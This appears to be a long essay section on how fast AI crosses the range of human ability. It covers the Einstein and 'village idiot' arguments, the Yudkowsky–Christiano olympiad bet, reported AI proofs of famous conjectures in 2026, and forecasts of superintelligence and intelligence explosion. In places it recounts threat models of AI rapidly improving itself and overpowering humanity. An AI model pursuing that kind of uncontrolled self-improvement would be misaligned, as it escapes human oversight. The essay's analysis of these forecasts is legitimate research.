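### Why a wide range could also mean a fast takeoff

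Some people have even used a wide range as an argument for speed. Towards Keeperhood (2024), in *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, starts from the year 1905, when Einstein explained Brownian motion, proposed that light comes in packets and introduced special relativity, all while working full time at the Swiss patent office. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Einstein achieved far more than other leading physicists.
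2. His brain was much like theirs, and had not had three times as much training.
3. So, near his level, a small change in a mind's design can make a large difference to what it achieves.
4. So an AI near that level might improve suddenly after a small change, even if it does nothing to improve itself.

This combines Hofstadter's view that Einstein belongs far to the right with Yudkowsky's view that Einstein's brain was nearly the same as anyone's. Together they suggest that a machine's performance could improve greatly with very little development effort. If so, Grace's evidence that people differ enormously in achievement is not reassuring.

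The first step may exaggerate Einstein's lead, as one reader pointed out. If two physicists always start the same problems together, and one needs ten months for each problem while the other needs eleven, the first makes every discovery, although they differ in speed by only 10%. Part of Einstein's record may reflect this advantage of finishing first. A machine slightly better than he was would also finish first, but it wouldn't necessarily discover much more than people would have discovered soon afterward. This advantage explains general relativity less well, since nobody else seems to have been close to the full theory for most of the time he worked on it.

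Another reader suggested that evolution never selected for skill at abstract physics, because our ancestors had no use for it. A few lucky changes could then make one person much better at it than others. AI developers already optimize their systems for mathematics and science, so they may use up the easy gains before those systems reach Einstein's level. Christiano applied the same reasoning to chimps, and it has the same weakness here. Developers can only optimize for things they have thought of, and someone who finds a better method could still cause a jump.

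The more serious difficulty is that few random changes help. Einstein was one of billions of people, and the same kinds of small variation that produced him also produced everyone else. Towards Keeperhood compares a person 5.4 standard deviations above average with one at 6.4, and calls the difference a small change. On a bell curve, about one person in 30 million reaches the first level and about one in 13 billion reaches the second. If AI designs varied in the same way, a developer who made changes at random would need about 30 million training runs to reach even the first level, which is more than anyone can afford for a large model.

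Developers instead try many changes on small, cheap models and keep the ones that help. The best of 1,000 random attempts is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and developers can then start again from that one, much as a breeder does. How quickly they progress depends on how much each attempt costs and whether a change that helps a small model also helps a large one. We can't learn either of these from Einstein's example, which shows at most that good small changes exist, at least for brains.

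It may not show even that much for a well-designed machine. If Einstein's brain was better mainly because it had fewer harmful mutations, as Grace's explanation implies, an AI with few faults left could not improve so easily by removing them, and would need something that even Einstein did not have.

### From one leap to many

An intelligence explosion requires continuing gains, so a single leap past Einstein would not be one. Chalmers had also cited a difference between humans as evidence that gains would continue. He wrote that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important. He concluded that a 10% gain in ability would probably allow a machine to build a successor with a gain of well over 10%.

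In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes two objections. The first is that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. The second is that Chalmers has not shown that Turing was only slightly better at design than his contemporaries. Many of them may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they couldn't do what he did, which suggests that he was much better at design.

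Thorstad gives several general reasons to expect the gains to shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold.

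The chip figure is close to what Hanson asked for in 1998, a count of the people who had worked on computer hardware. With a doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that time, so each needed about 1.14 times as much research as the one before. That is far below 2, the point at which Yudkowsky's old series of ever-faster researchers stops reaching infinity. Research rose 18-fold over those 21 doublings, while the researchers in the series would by the end think roughly two million times as fast.

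So the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would prevent an explosion only if it increased very quickly. Thorstad's other reasons for doubting an explosion are stronger. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, faster chips will give researchers more time to think without making them much better at it. Each new generation also needs mines, factories and electricity, and one slow step can hold up all the others. Physics also limits how small transistors can get, and Thorstad puts the smallest at only about ten atoms across already. Shrinking them to a single atom would fit about a hundred times as many on a chip, which is six or seven more doublings. Any further gains would have to come from more chips, different hardware or better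 software.

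## 2023 to 2026: what language models showed about the distance

Until 2023, people predicting how fast AI would cross the human range had to argue from brains, apes or game programs. In March of that year OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model (a program that learns to predict text). It could write essays, explain jokes, produce working code and answer questions on almost any subject. It gave people a machine they could plausibly place on Yudkowsky's line, somewhere near the point he labeled "village idiot".

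A LessWrong user soon turned the line into a forecast. Suppose GPT-2, from 2019, was about as intelligent as a chimp, and GPT-4 was a little past the village idiot. That step took four years. If Einstein is much closer to the village idiot than the chimp is, a machine as good as Einstein should follow within about a year, which the user thought very unlikely. Alexander's FAQ had three possible spacings of the levels, counting the version with Shulman's even steps, and we can date the next step on each of them by assuming that equal distances take equal time:

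| Scale | Chimp to village idiot | Village idiot to Einstein | Einstein-level machine due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow human range | 30 points, 4 years | 10 points, 16 months | Mid-2024 |
| Even spacing | 30 points, 4 years | 60 points, 8 years | 2031 |
| Wide human range | 30 points, 4 years | 140 points, almost 19 years | Late 2041 |

No artificial Einstein had appeared by mid-2024, so the narrow scale failed this test. But the labels "village idiot" and "Einstein" are hard to apply to AI. Other users objected that GPT-4 could not do most of what a village idiot uses a brain for, such as moving a body around a house while carrying out a day-long plan. Someone replied that this was like judging a dolphin by how well it climbs trees.

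Yudkowsky was surprised too. He said in an interview around that time that GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. He thought he had made a predictable mistake, because it is easier to imagine a machine with all human abilities than one with an odd selection of them.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 an X user wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defense, he said that he had won a bet about it against people who disagreed with him, and that crossing the distance had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

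The 7% is hard to interpret. If machines reached the village idiot's level in 2024, they had been crossing the human range for only about a year when he wrote, and none had reached Einstein's level. Five years is also about 60 times as long as the month in his 2006 scenario, which he called implausible at the time. The 7% does fit Bostrom's more cautious claim that building a machine as smart as the village idiot would take longer than improving it from there.

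On LessWrong, people then argued about what Yudkowsky had conceded. One participant had long thought the chart was the clearest example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about AI, and was glad to see him admit it. Another was confused, because the 2008 essay was about how much room there is above humans, and no language model had changed that. The first participant apologized for being sloppy, but Yudkowsky said there was nothing to take back. He had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and had not been thinking about the space above humans.

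The essay's defenders were right that it did not contain the forecast, but its author and others had believed something like it. A participant who had once worked at MIRI recalled people there claiming that AI would go from almost no intellectual ability to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months.

Yudkowsky can make this concession and still believe that Einstein's brain was nearly the same as anyone's, and that minds far above Einstein's are possible. He gives up only the inference that a short distance takes a short time to cross. Language models are a good example of why that inference fails. One participant pointed out that Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's much better GPT-5 have roughly the same architecture and training, with various tweaks, and compared them to the village idiot and Einstein. GPT-2 and GPT-4 also have similar designs, but OpenAI needed four years and thousands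 of times as much computing power to get from one to the other.

### The olympiad bet

The bet was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which some of the world's best school students attempt six problems. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in 2021, they had trouble finding a disagreement that the next few years would resolve. They settled on whether an AI would be good enough to win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any year's contest up to 2025.

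In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold, and Christiano conceded that he had lost. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under his rules, so his other prediction held.

The two men had staked only their credibility. Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, that person would have favored Christiano by only 92 to 84. Christiano suggested this scoring method but then moved it to a footnote, saying that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question and that a smaller change of mind would be reasonable. He had also written that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

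This is a weak defense of the chart. Yudkowsky put the odds at about five to one against a gold medal. The bet was also about a date, while the chart, as he later explained it, was about the time between two levels. Someone could have expected a gold medal by 2025 and still thought it would take another 50 years for a machine to do anything that would impress a professional mathematician.

### Sixteen months from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

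That second wait turned out to be short:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1, the first widely used "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering |
| July 2025 | Two models reach gold-medal standard at the olympiad |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points |
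| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| October 6, 2026 | OpenAI releases about 700 results at once, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis |
| November 20, 2026 | The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude |
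| December 2, 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem |

Not all mathematicians found the earlier results impressive. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its general form, says that a certain kind of function built from polynomials can always be reversed. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that the counterexample AI helped find fits in a single social media post and leaves the two-dimensional case open. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", because there are a great many polynomials and machines are better than people at checking them. If all of AI's discoveries were like this, they would be evidence of little more than an ability to check many cases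 quickly.

With earlier results, one could still wonder whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. Nobody said this about the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a function called the zeta function all lie on one line, which implies a precise estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a reaction from Yudkowsky pointing out that this was also the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

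Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to attack the Riemann hypothesis, had failed to resolve it but found a new partial result. The successful attempt took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the search toward certain ideas while Claude developed the arguments, and he admits that he doesn't yet understand all of them. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

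Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day, using several independent checkers. A mathematician who wrote 100 lines of Lean a day, 250 days a year, would take 680 years to write that much. So part of Claude's contribution was what Vinge called weak superhumanity, doing a very large amount of human-like work very quickly.

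The invariant subspace problem had a much shorter answer. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space in an orderly way, and Hilbert space is like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem asks whether every operator on Hilbert space must leave some smaller flat slice, other than the zero point, in place. Mathematicians had worked on it for most of a century, and Claude built an operator that leaves no such slice in place. Antipov (2026) puts the paper's length in the title, *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"). For Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), reviewers rebuilt the Lean version of the proof from scratch. It passed three separate proof checkers, and its statement matched the original problem. A person who knew what to write could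 have written those five pages in a week, so speed at writing proofs explains much less here, though Claude may have tried a huge number of other ideas first.

The crossing took 16 months if we count from olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis, and three years and eight months if we count from GPT-4. If GPT-4 was the village idiot and the Riemann proof is worthy of Einstein, going from one to the other took slightly less time than going from GPT-2 to GPT-4. On Alexander's scale, with the village idiot at 90 points, this would put Einstein at about 118. That is much closer to the village idiot than Hofstadter thought, but further than on the narrow scale, which puts Einstein at 100. This result covers only mathematics, and equal times don't mean equal effort, because companies were spending far more on AI by the end of the period than at the beginning.

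People who knew the field had expected the last part to take far longer, as forecasts collected by Zvi show. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for a proof was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and still 2035 a week before the announcement. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 only 35 days before it. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which carry million-dollar prizes. Yudkowsky had underestimated how long a machine would spend at the level of ordinary people, but nearly everyone else overestimated how long it would take to get from good mathematicians to the greatest ones. Chess programs had also covered the upper part of the range faster than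 the lower part.

One person, Alessandro Maria Masullo, may have been close behind. He has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without help from AI, though he says it still has many problems. If he can repair it, the machine's lead over the best human was fairly small on this question, though not necessarily on the hundreds of others.

### From a cow to a ring around the sun

The Riemann hypothesis had already appeared in an old description of a hard takeoff, in Alexander's essay about OpenAI. To explain what Bostrom and others were worried about, he described an AI that starts with the intelligence of a cow and within a month proves the hypothesis and starts building a giant ring in orbit around the sun.

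The successful work on the hypothesis took about six weeks, which is close to Alexander's month, but his month starts with a machine at the level of a cow. Claude could already do research mathematics when the project began, and people had needed several years to get it there from something like a cow's level. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to championship play in about a day and a half, after researchers had spent decades finding a method that could do this.

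There is also no ring around the sun. Alexander assumed, as most people did at the time, that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could do almost anything. In December 2026 we have the proof, but world output has not doubled within four years, as it would in Christiano's slow takeoff. Alexander was wrong about the speed, and also wrong to treat intelligence as a single quantity that raises every ability together.

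One participant in the LessWrong thread thought it was too soon to call this a slow takeoff, because the old debate was mostly about what happens after AI starts to do AI research, and in 2025 people were still doing most of that work. Yudkowsky had expected AI to cross the human range quickly mainly because machines would improve themselves. On this view, the years since GPT-4 show how quickly people can improve a machine across that range, and testing the rest of the theory would take a machine that improves itself. This is right, and the same limitation applied to chess and Go, but Yudkowsky himself counted these years against his forecast.

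### Why the crossing took years

Several people in the thread tried to explain why language models stayed near the human level for so long. One suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a machine can make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. Language models were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including many worked solutions, and this may hide how poorly they reason. On this view, adding knowledge raises performance slowly, so the models move through the human range gradually, and the old chart might still be right about intelligence itself.

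The evidence for this is that a person improves much more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does. The reply was that nobody has tried very hard to fix this, because a program can easily play another million games. Larger networks also learn more from the same amount of data, and by the reply's rough estimates, game-playing networks are about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are themselves 10 to 100 times smaller than a human brain. Some of the difference may therefore come from size and would shrink with bigger networks.

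The mathematics of late 2026 fits the knowledge explanation only in part. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many things that people had "toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. We would expect such a proof from a reader with a perfect memory and ordinary insight. At first glance, the full Riemann proof looked completely different to him. Alpöge said that Claude at one point proposed linking a chain of mathematical steps whose length grows with the size of the numbers involved, and he expected that line alone to astonish other mathematicians. It is getting hard to say what a machine that can do this lacks in intelligence, at least in mathematics.

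Another explanation is that language models learn mostly by imitating text that people wrote, so they reach the level of an ordinary writer quickly and then slow down. The internet has a huge amount of writing by ordinary people but very little by Einstein. A program that learns in some other way might not slow down at that level.

However, a model that learns by imitating people could in principle surpass them, as *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) argues. For a simple case, suppose that 101 experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A machine that has learned to predict the majority's answer is right 98% of the time. Yudkowsky made a different argument for the same conclusion in 2023. The text on the internet includes the results sections of scientific papers, and to predict those perfectly, a machine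 would have to know how the experiments turned out, which is harder than writing the papers. Neither argument shows how soon a model would surpass the people it learns from.

Another objection was that there had been no slowdown to explain. One participant pointed to measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which had risen smoothly from before GPT-4 to well after it and, if anything, had begun to rise faster. A defender of the imitation theory replied that this was the wrong measure. A single training run takes a network from random noise to roughly human performance within months, just by using more computing power, but every gain after that needs new research by people. Yudkowsky had imagined a process going from random noise to superhuman without a pause.

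These two accounts are compatible. Suppose, as the first of the two also said, that performance rises by about the same amount each time developers use ten times as much computing power. A training run that lasts 100 days will then improve the model about as much between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100, and the next equal gain would take until day 1,000 on the same computers. Someone watching the run would see the model improve quickly and then almost stop, while someone comparing the best models from year to year would see steady progress, because companies keep buying more computers. Both patterns would appear wherever the human level was, so the apparent slowdown near our level isn't strong evidence that imitation caused it.

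Some participants did not think that current models belonged on the chart. If a language model resembles a human mind only from the outside, its slow progress is little evidence about a machine that has whatever makes humans generally intelligent. One of them still expected such a machine to go from village idiot to Einstein very quickly. This could be true, but the argument makes the chart very hard to refute, because any machine that crosses the range slowly can be declared the wrong kind. For the chart to make a real prediction, its defenders would have to say beforehand how to recognize the right kind.

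As a more practical test, one participant asked whether there is any profession in which an AI working alone is as good as the worst people who do it for a living. In 2025 the participant doubted this for many professions, even though AI might be better at most of the separate tasks, but thought therapy and tutoring might be exceptions.

### Theorems and weddings

By this test, the trouble with AI is that its abilities are so uneven. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that this slows progress. A machine's results at a job depend mostly on the parts it does best while it is far below people, and on the parts it does worst once it is near the human level. Chess programs went through this during the years when they calculated better than any champion but judged positions worse. A general machine would have many more parts to catch up on. The same participant concluded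 that a machine built more like a human brain might have a faster takeoff, since it would have fewer odd weaknesses.

Understanding AI suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky thought this was unlikely to last. He wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the result to a company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That enrichment is too low for a bomb, but the same machinery might reach 90%, which is high enough.

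*Understanding AI* is more cautious. Proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work used to make AI models more capable, so the proof could be an early sign of faster progress, but nobody knows whether it is.

One reason for doubt is that a model has to train something to test an idea about training AI, whereas it can check an idea in mathematics by reasoning further or running a proof checker. If every attempt takes days and a lot of computing power, the model can't make up for poor ideas by trying a huge number of them, as it may have done in mathematics, so it has to be good at choosing which experiments to run.

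That kind of judgment may improve more slowly than skill at proofs if machines need quick feedback as much as the human experts in Sotala's review did. Models get a clear answer every time they try to prove a theorem, but nobody can quickly tell them whether a research program was a good idea.

The Riemann project is limited evidence about how well models choose research problems and directions, because Alpöge chose the problem and steered the early search. Claude did take on more as the work went on. The ability to choose well may matter more for an intelligence explosion than any theorem, since people will limit the pace of research for as long as they have to make these choices.

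### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test in which developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal, reports that Hassabis expects machines with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years.

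The idea appeals to people on both sides of the argument about imitation. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Richard Sutton thinks that language models only learn what a person would say next and so depend on concepts that people already have. On that view, a model trained on data from 1900 could never come up with relativity. Patel replies that imitation and learning from experience can work together. Hassabis's test could show which of them is right, because no book from 1911 contains the answer for a model to imitate.

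This test would be hard to run. Much less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a model might fail because it had read too little to think well about anything. The developers would have to remove every footnote and preface added later. They would also have to avoid hinting at the answer in the question, since asking a model for a new theory of gravity reveals that there is one to find. Einstein had to work that out for himself, although the model could read his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, which he had already published by 1911.

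A pass would also be easier to interpret than a failure. Yudkowsky's old complaint about ranking minds by whether they have discovered general relativity applies here too. Every physicist of 1911 except Einstein would also have failed, so we would not know from a failure whether the machine was a year or a century behind him.

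## 2023 to 2026: forecasts that use human differences as a unit

Hassabis's test compares a machine with one physicist, but most forecasters compare machines with whole populations, using percentiles, standard deviations, or the gap between an ordinary professional and the best one. Within the human range, these measures all rank people in the same order, so the choice between them matters little. Above the best human, a phrase like "twice as far again" can describe very different machines depending on the measure.

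### Percentiles stop at the best person

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, divide the way there and beyond into levels, based on how many skilled adults a machine outperforms. The last column of the table converts their percentiles into standard deviations, assuming that skill follows a bell curve and that a million people have it:

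| Level | Performance required | Standard deviations above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | – |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | 0 |
| Expert | 90th percentile | 1.3 |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | 2.3 |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | 4.8 |

The step from Virtuoso to Superhuman is about as large as the previous two steps combined. Morris and colleagues compare machines only with people who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English, so a machine could write better English than a typical person worldwide without being Competent.

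An AI must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level as a general system. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging overall, although it was already Competent at short essays and simple programs. They rated the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman, but only at chess.

A percentile shows rank, so it can't measure how far a machine surpasses the best person. A machine that barely beats the best person and one that is a thousand times better both count as Superhuman, and the scale has no separate level for a mind a few times as capable as a human's.

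Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at DeepMind have since proposed a more detailed version in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They would test machines on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and compare the scores on each with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Each machine would then have ten percentiles instead of one level.

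Most people would be below the median on at least one of the ten faculties, so a machine at the median on all ten would be unusual. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be at or above the median on every one. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher. Matching a typical person on every faculty is therefore harder than being as capable overall as a typical person.

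Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set the top threshold far above any individual. They define AGI as matching the median human. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, while taking at most about a tenth of the time. An ASI would therefore have to do hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work in about a year. This definition addresses Damien Sullivan's old objection that a machine slightly better than the best engineer is still less capable than Boeing. A machine three times as capable as the best human, on any sensible measure, would probably fall in the very wide gap between the two definitions, which Genewein and colleagues say they don't need to subdivide.

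### One company's two meanings of AGI

Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote both 2026 papers, subdivides the human range. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds can do, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. In December 2025, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

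That is a direct forecast of how long a general machine will take to cross the human range. The predicted time is far longer than the month in Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario and far shorter than the 49 years chess programs took.

In September 2026, CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* said Legg was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He thought it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived.

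Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, uses "AGI" for the top of the human range. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying in January 2026 that AGI requires all human cognitive capabilities, up to those of Einstein and Picasso, and that he expected it in five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's full AGI follows between 2031 and 2034, so the two founders agreed fairly well despite their different headline dates. By the middle of the year, Hassabis said 2030, give or take a year. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, prefers Hassabis's January position and doesn't expect AGI this decade.

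Uneven abilities complicate both definitions. AI has already produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, as Genewein and colleagues note, while Legg still puts minimal AGI in the future. By most standards the proof is an exceptional achievement, so machines are doing some of what full AGI requires before they can do everything that minimal AGI does. (Hassabis might not count it. He said in January that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one.)

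### Two gaps above the best

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research and have superintelligence by the end of 2027. The first milestone is a superhuman coder. The group's *Timelines Forecast* requires this AI to work at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer, and requires the company to be able to run 30 copies of it for each coder on its staff. Together, the copies would do 900 times as much work as the staff would if every coder were as good as the best.

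The later milestones are vaguer. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* describes a superintelligent AI researcher as "vastly better than the best human researcher" and artificial superintelligence as "much better than the best human at every cognitive task".

In December 2025 the group replaced "vastly" and "much" with a number. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the best human researcher at the company is twice the gap between that person and the median researcher there:

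machine − best = 2 × (best − median)

Each term is a position in standard deviations. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the machine has to be 9 standard deviations above the median. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion would be that good. The group suggests imagining that we could keep drawing researchers from parallel Earths until we found one.

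To count as artificial superintelligence, an AI must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This sets a higher threshold in larger professions for no good reason. The best of 1,000 people is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median and the best of two million is about 4.9, so the AI would have to be 9.3 standard deviations above the median in the first profession and 14.7 in the second. The group therefore defines the median professional as what the median would be if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job.

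This clearly defines where a machine ranks, but it doesn't determine how much more the machine would get done. IQ, whose points are fifteenths of a standard deviation, has the same drawback.

### Twenty-two times or 512 times

To get from position to output, a forecaster has to decide what a gap is worth. Suppose the best researcher produces 8 times as much as the median one. We can describe the gap between them as 7 extra units of output or as a multiplication by 8. Both are correct for these two people, but they diverge above the best:

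| Researcher | Linear scale (add 7) | Logarithmic scale (multiply by 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Median human | 1 | 1 |
| Best human | 8 | 8 |
| One further gap | 15 | 64 |
| Two further gaps | 22 | 512 |

A superintelligent AI researcher, as defined, falls in the last row. It could be less than three times as productive as the best human, or 64 times as productive.

Data on people can help a little in choosing between the scales. Someone halfway between the median and the best, in standard deviations, would produce 4.5 units on the linear scale and 2.8 on the logarithmic one. Shockley found that counts of papers follow a lognormal distribution, which fits the logarithmic scale better. But his evidence also ends at the best human, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues beyond that.

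The AI Futures Model uses the logarithmic version for "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. One reader of the model assumed that the best researchers' taste is 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. The reader calculated that the machine, at 9 standard deviations, would then have ideas 3.7³, or about 50, times as good as the median researcher's, but had no idea whether that was true. On the linear scale, the figure would be 9.

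The choice matters even more once the machine uses its output to improve itself. Suppose a company's AI has just drawn level with its best researcher, and at that speed would take eight months to climb one more gap. After each gap it works faster, in proportion to its new output. The gaps might all be equally hard to climb, or each might take twice as much work as the one before:

| Gap above the best human | Linear, equally hard | Logarithmic, equally hard | Linear, twice as hard each time | Logarithmic, twice as hard each time |
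|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 4.3 months | 1 month | 8.5 months | 2 months |
| Third | 2.9 months | 4 days | 11.6 months | 2 weeks |
| Fourth | 2.2 months | 11 hours | 17.7 months | 4 days |

The time the machine takes to get two gaps above the best human varies only from 9 to about 16.5 months, but its progress after that differs more. In the last two columns, the work gets harder at the same rate, yet progress on the linear scale slows with every gap, while on the logarithmic scale the machine would climb any number of gaps in less than 11 months.

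Two forecasters could therefore agree about how good the best researchers are, how far above them superintelligence is and how fast ideas get harder to find, and still disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

### What ten times the computing power buys

This leaves open how much development effort it takes to move a machine across a gap in human ability. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to estimate this in 2025. He measures effort in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new method gets the same performance from a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has risen tenfold.

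In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold increase could buy three things at once: three times as many copies of an AI, 1.25 times the speed, and an improvement in quality of about 1.2 standard deviations within a human profession. His median forecast is that effective compute would rise a millionfold, or tenfold six times over, in the year after AI fully automates AI research:

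| | At full automation | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed of each | 50 times human | 200 times human |
| Total labor | 1 million people | 4 billion people |
| Quality of each | About the 10th-best AI researcher | About 6 standard deviations beyond the best human |

Greenblatt's main evidence for the quality figure is the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams. GPT-4 did better by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 in AP calculus. The average gain is 1.2, and he estimates that effective compute increased 10 to 30 times between the two models. OpenAI's later reasoning models also gained about one standard deviation each on programming and mathematics contests.

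Other evidence points to larger gains. People whose brains are 12% bigger than average score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A brain ten times as large would take about 20 such increases, which suggests a gain of 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. AlphaGo Zero's training suggests 2 to 4. Over a millionfold increase, the low estimate of 1 gives 6 standard deviations and the high estimate gives 36, so "1.2" looks much more precise than it is. Greenblatt himself acknowledges "huge error bars". He gives the brain figure less weight than the record of machine learning because he expects automated research to continue roughly the same trend, at least at first.

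He also considered measuring quality by rank, with each tenfold increase improving an AI's place in its profession by a factor of 20, for example from 1,000th to 50th. Among humans, the two measures roughly agree. In a field of two million people, a 20-fold improvement in rank equals 1.6 standard deviations for someone at the 75th percentile and 0.8 for someone in 1,000th place.

The two measures diverge above the human range. After the millionfold increase, the rank measure puts the AI level with the best person from a million Earths in a typical research field. The standard-deviation measure puts it 11 standard deviations above the median, and we would need more than a billion trillion Earths to find such a person. Greenblatt prefers the second measure because of Go, where he thinks the best program that could be built today would easily beat the best human from a billion Earths. That is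 a good reason to think the rank measure understates progress in Go, but it's less clear that AI research resembles Go, which has fixed rules and a winner at the end of every game.

Greenblatt's third method starts from how quickly AI crosses the human range in the company's own work. Suppose AI takes two years to get from the level of the median employee to that of the best few researchers, and full automation then produces five years of progress in one. The AI would advance by two and a half more gaps of that size in that year. Depending on which scale from our example is used, it would end up producing 26 or about 1,400 times as much as the median researcher.

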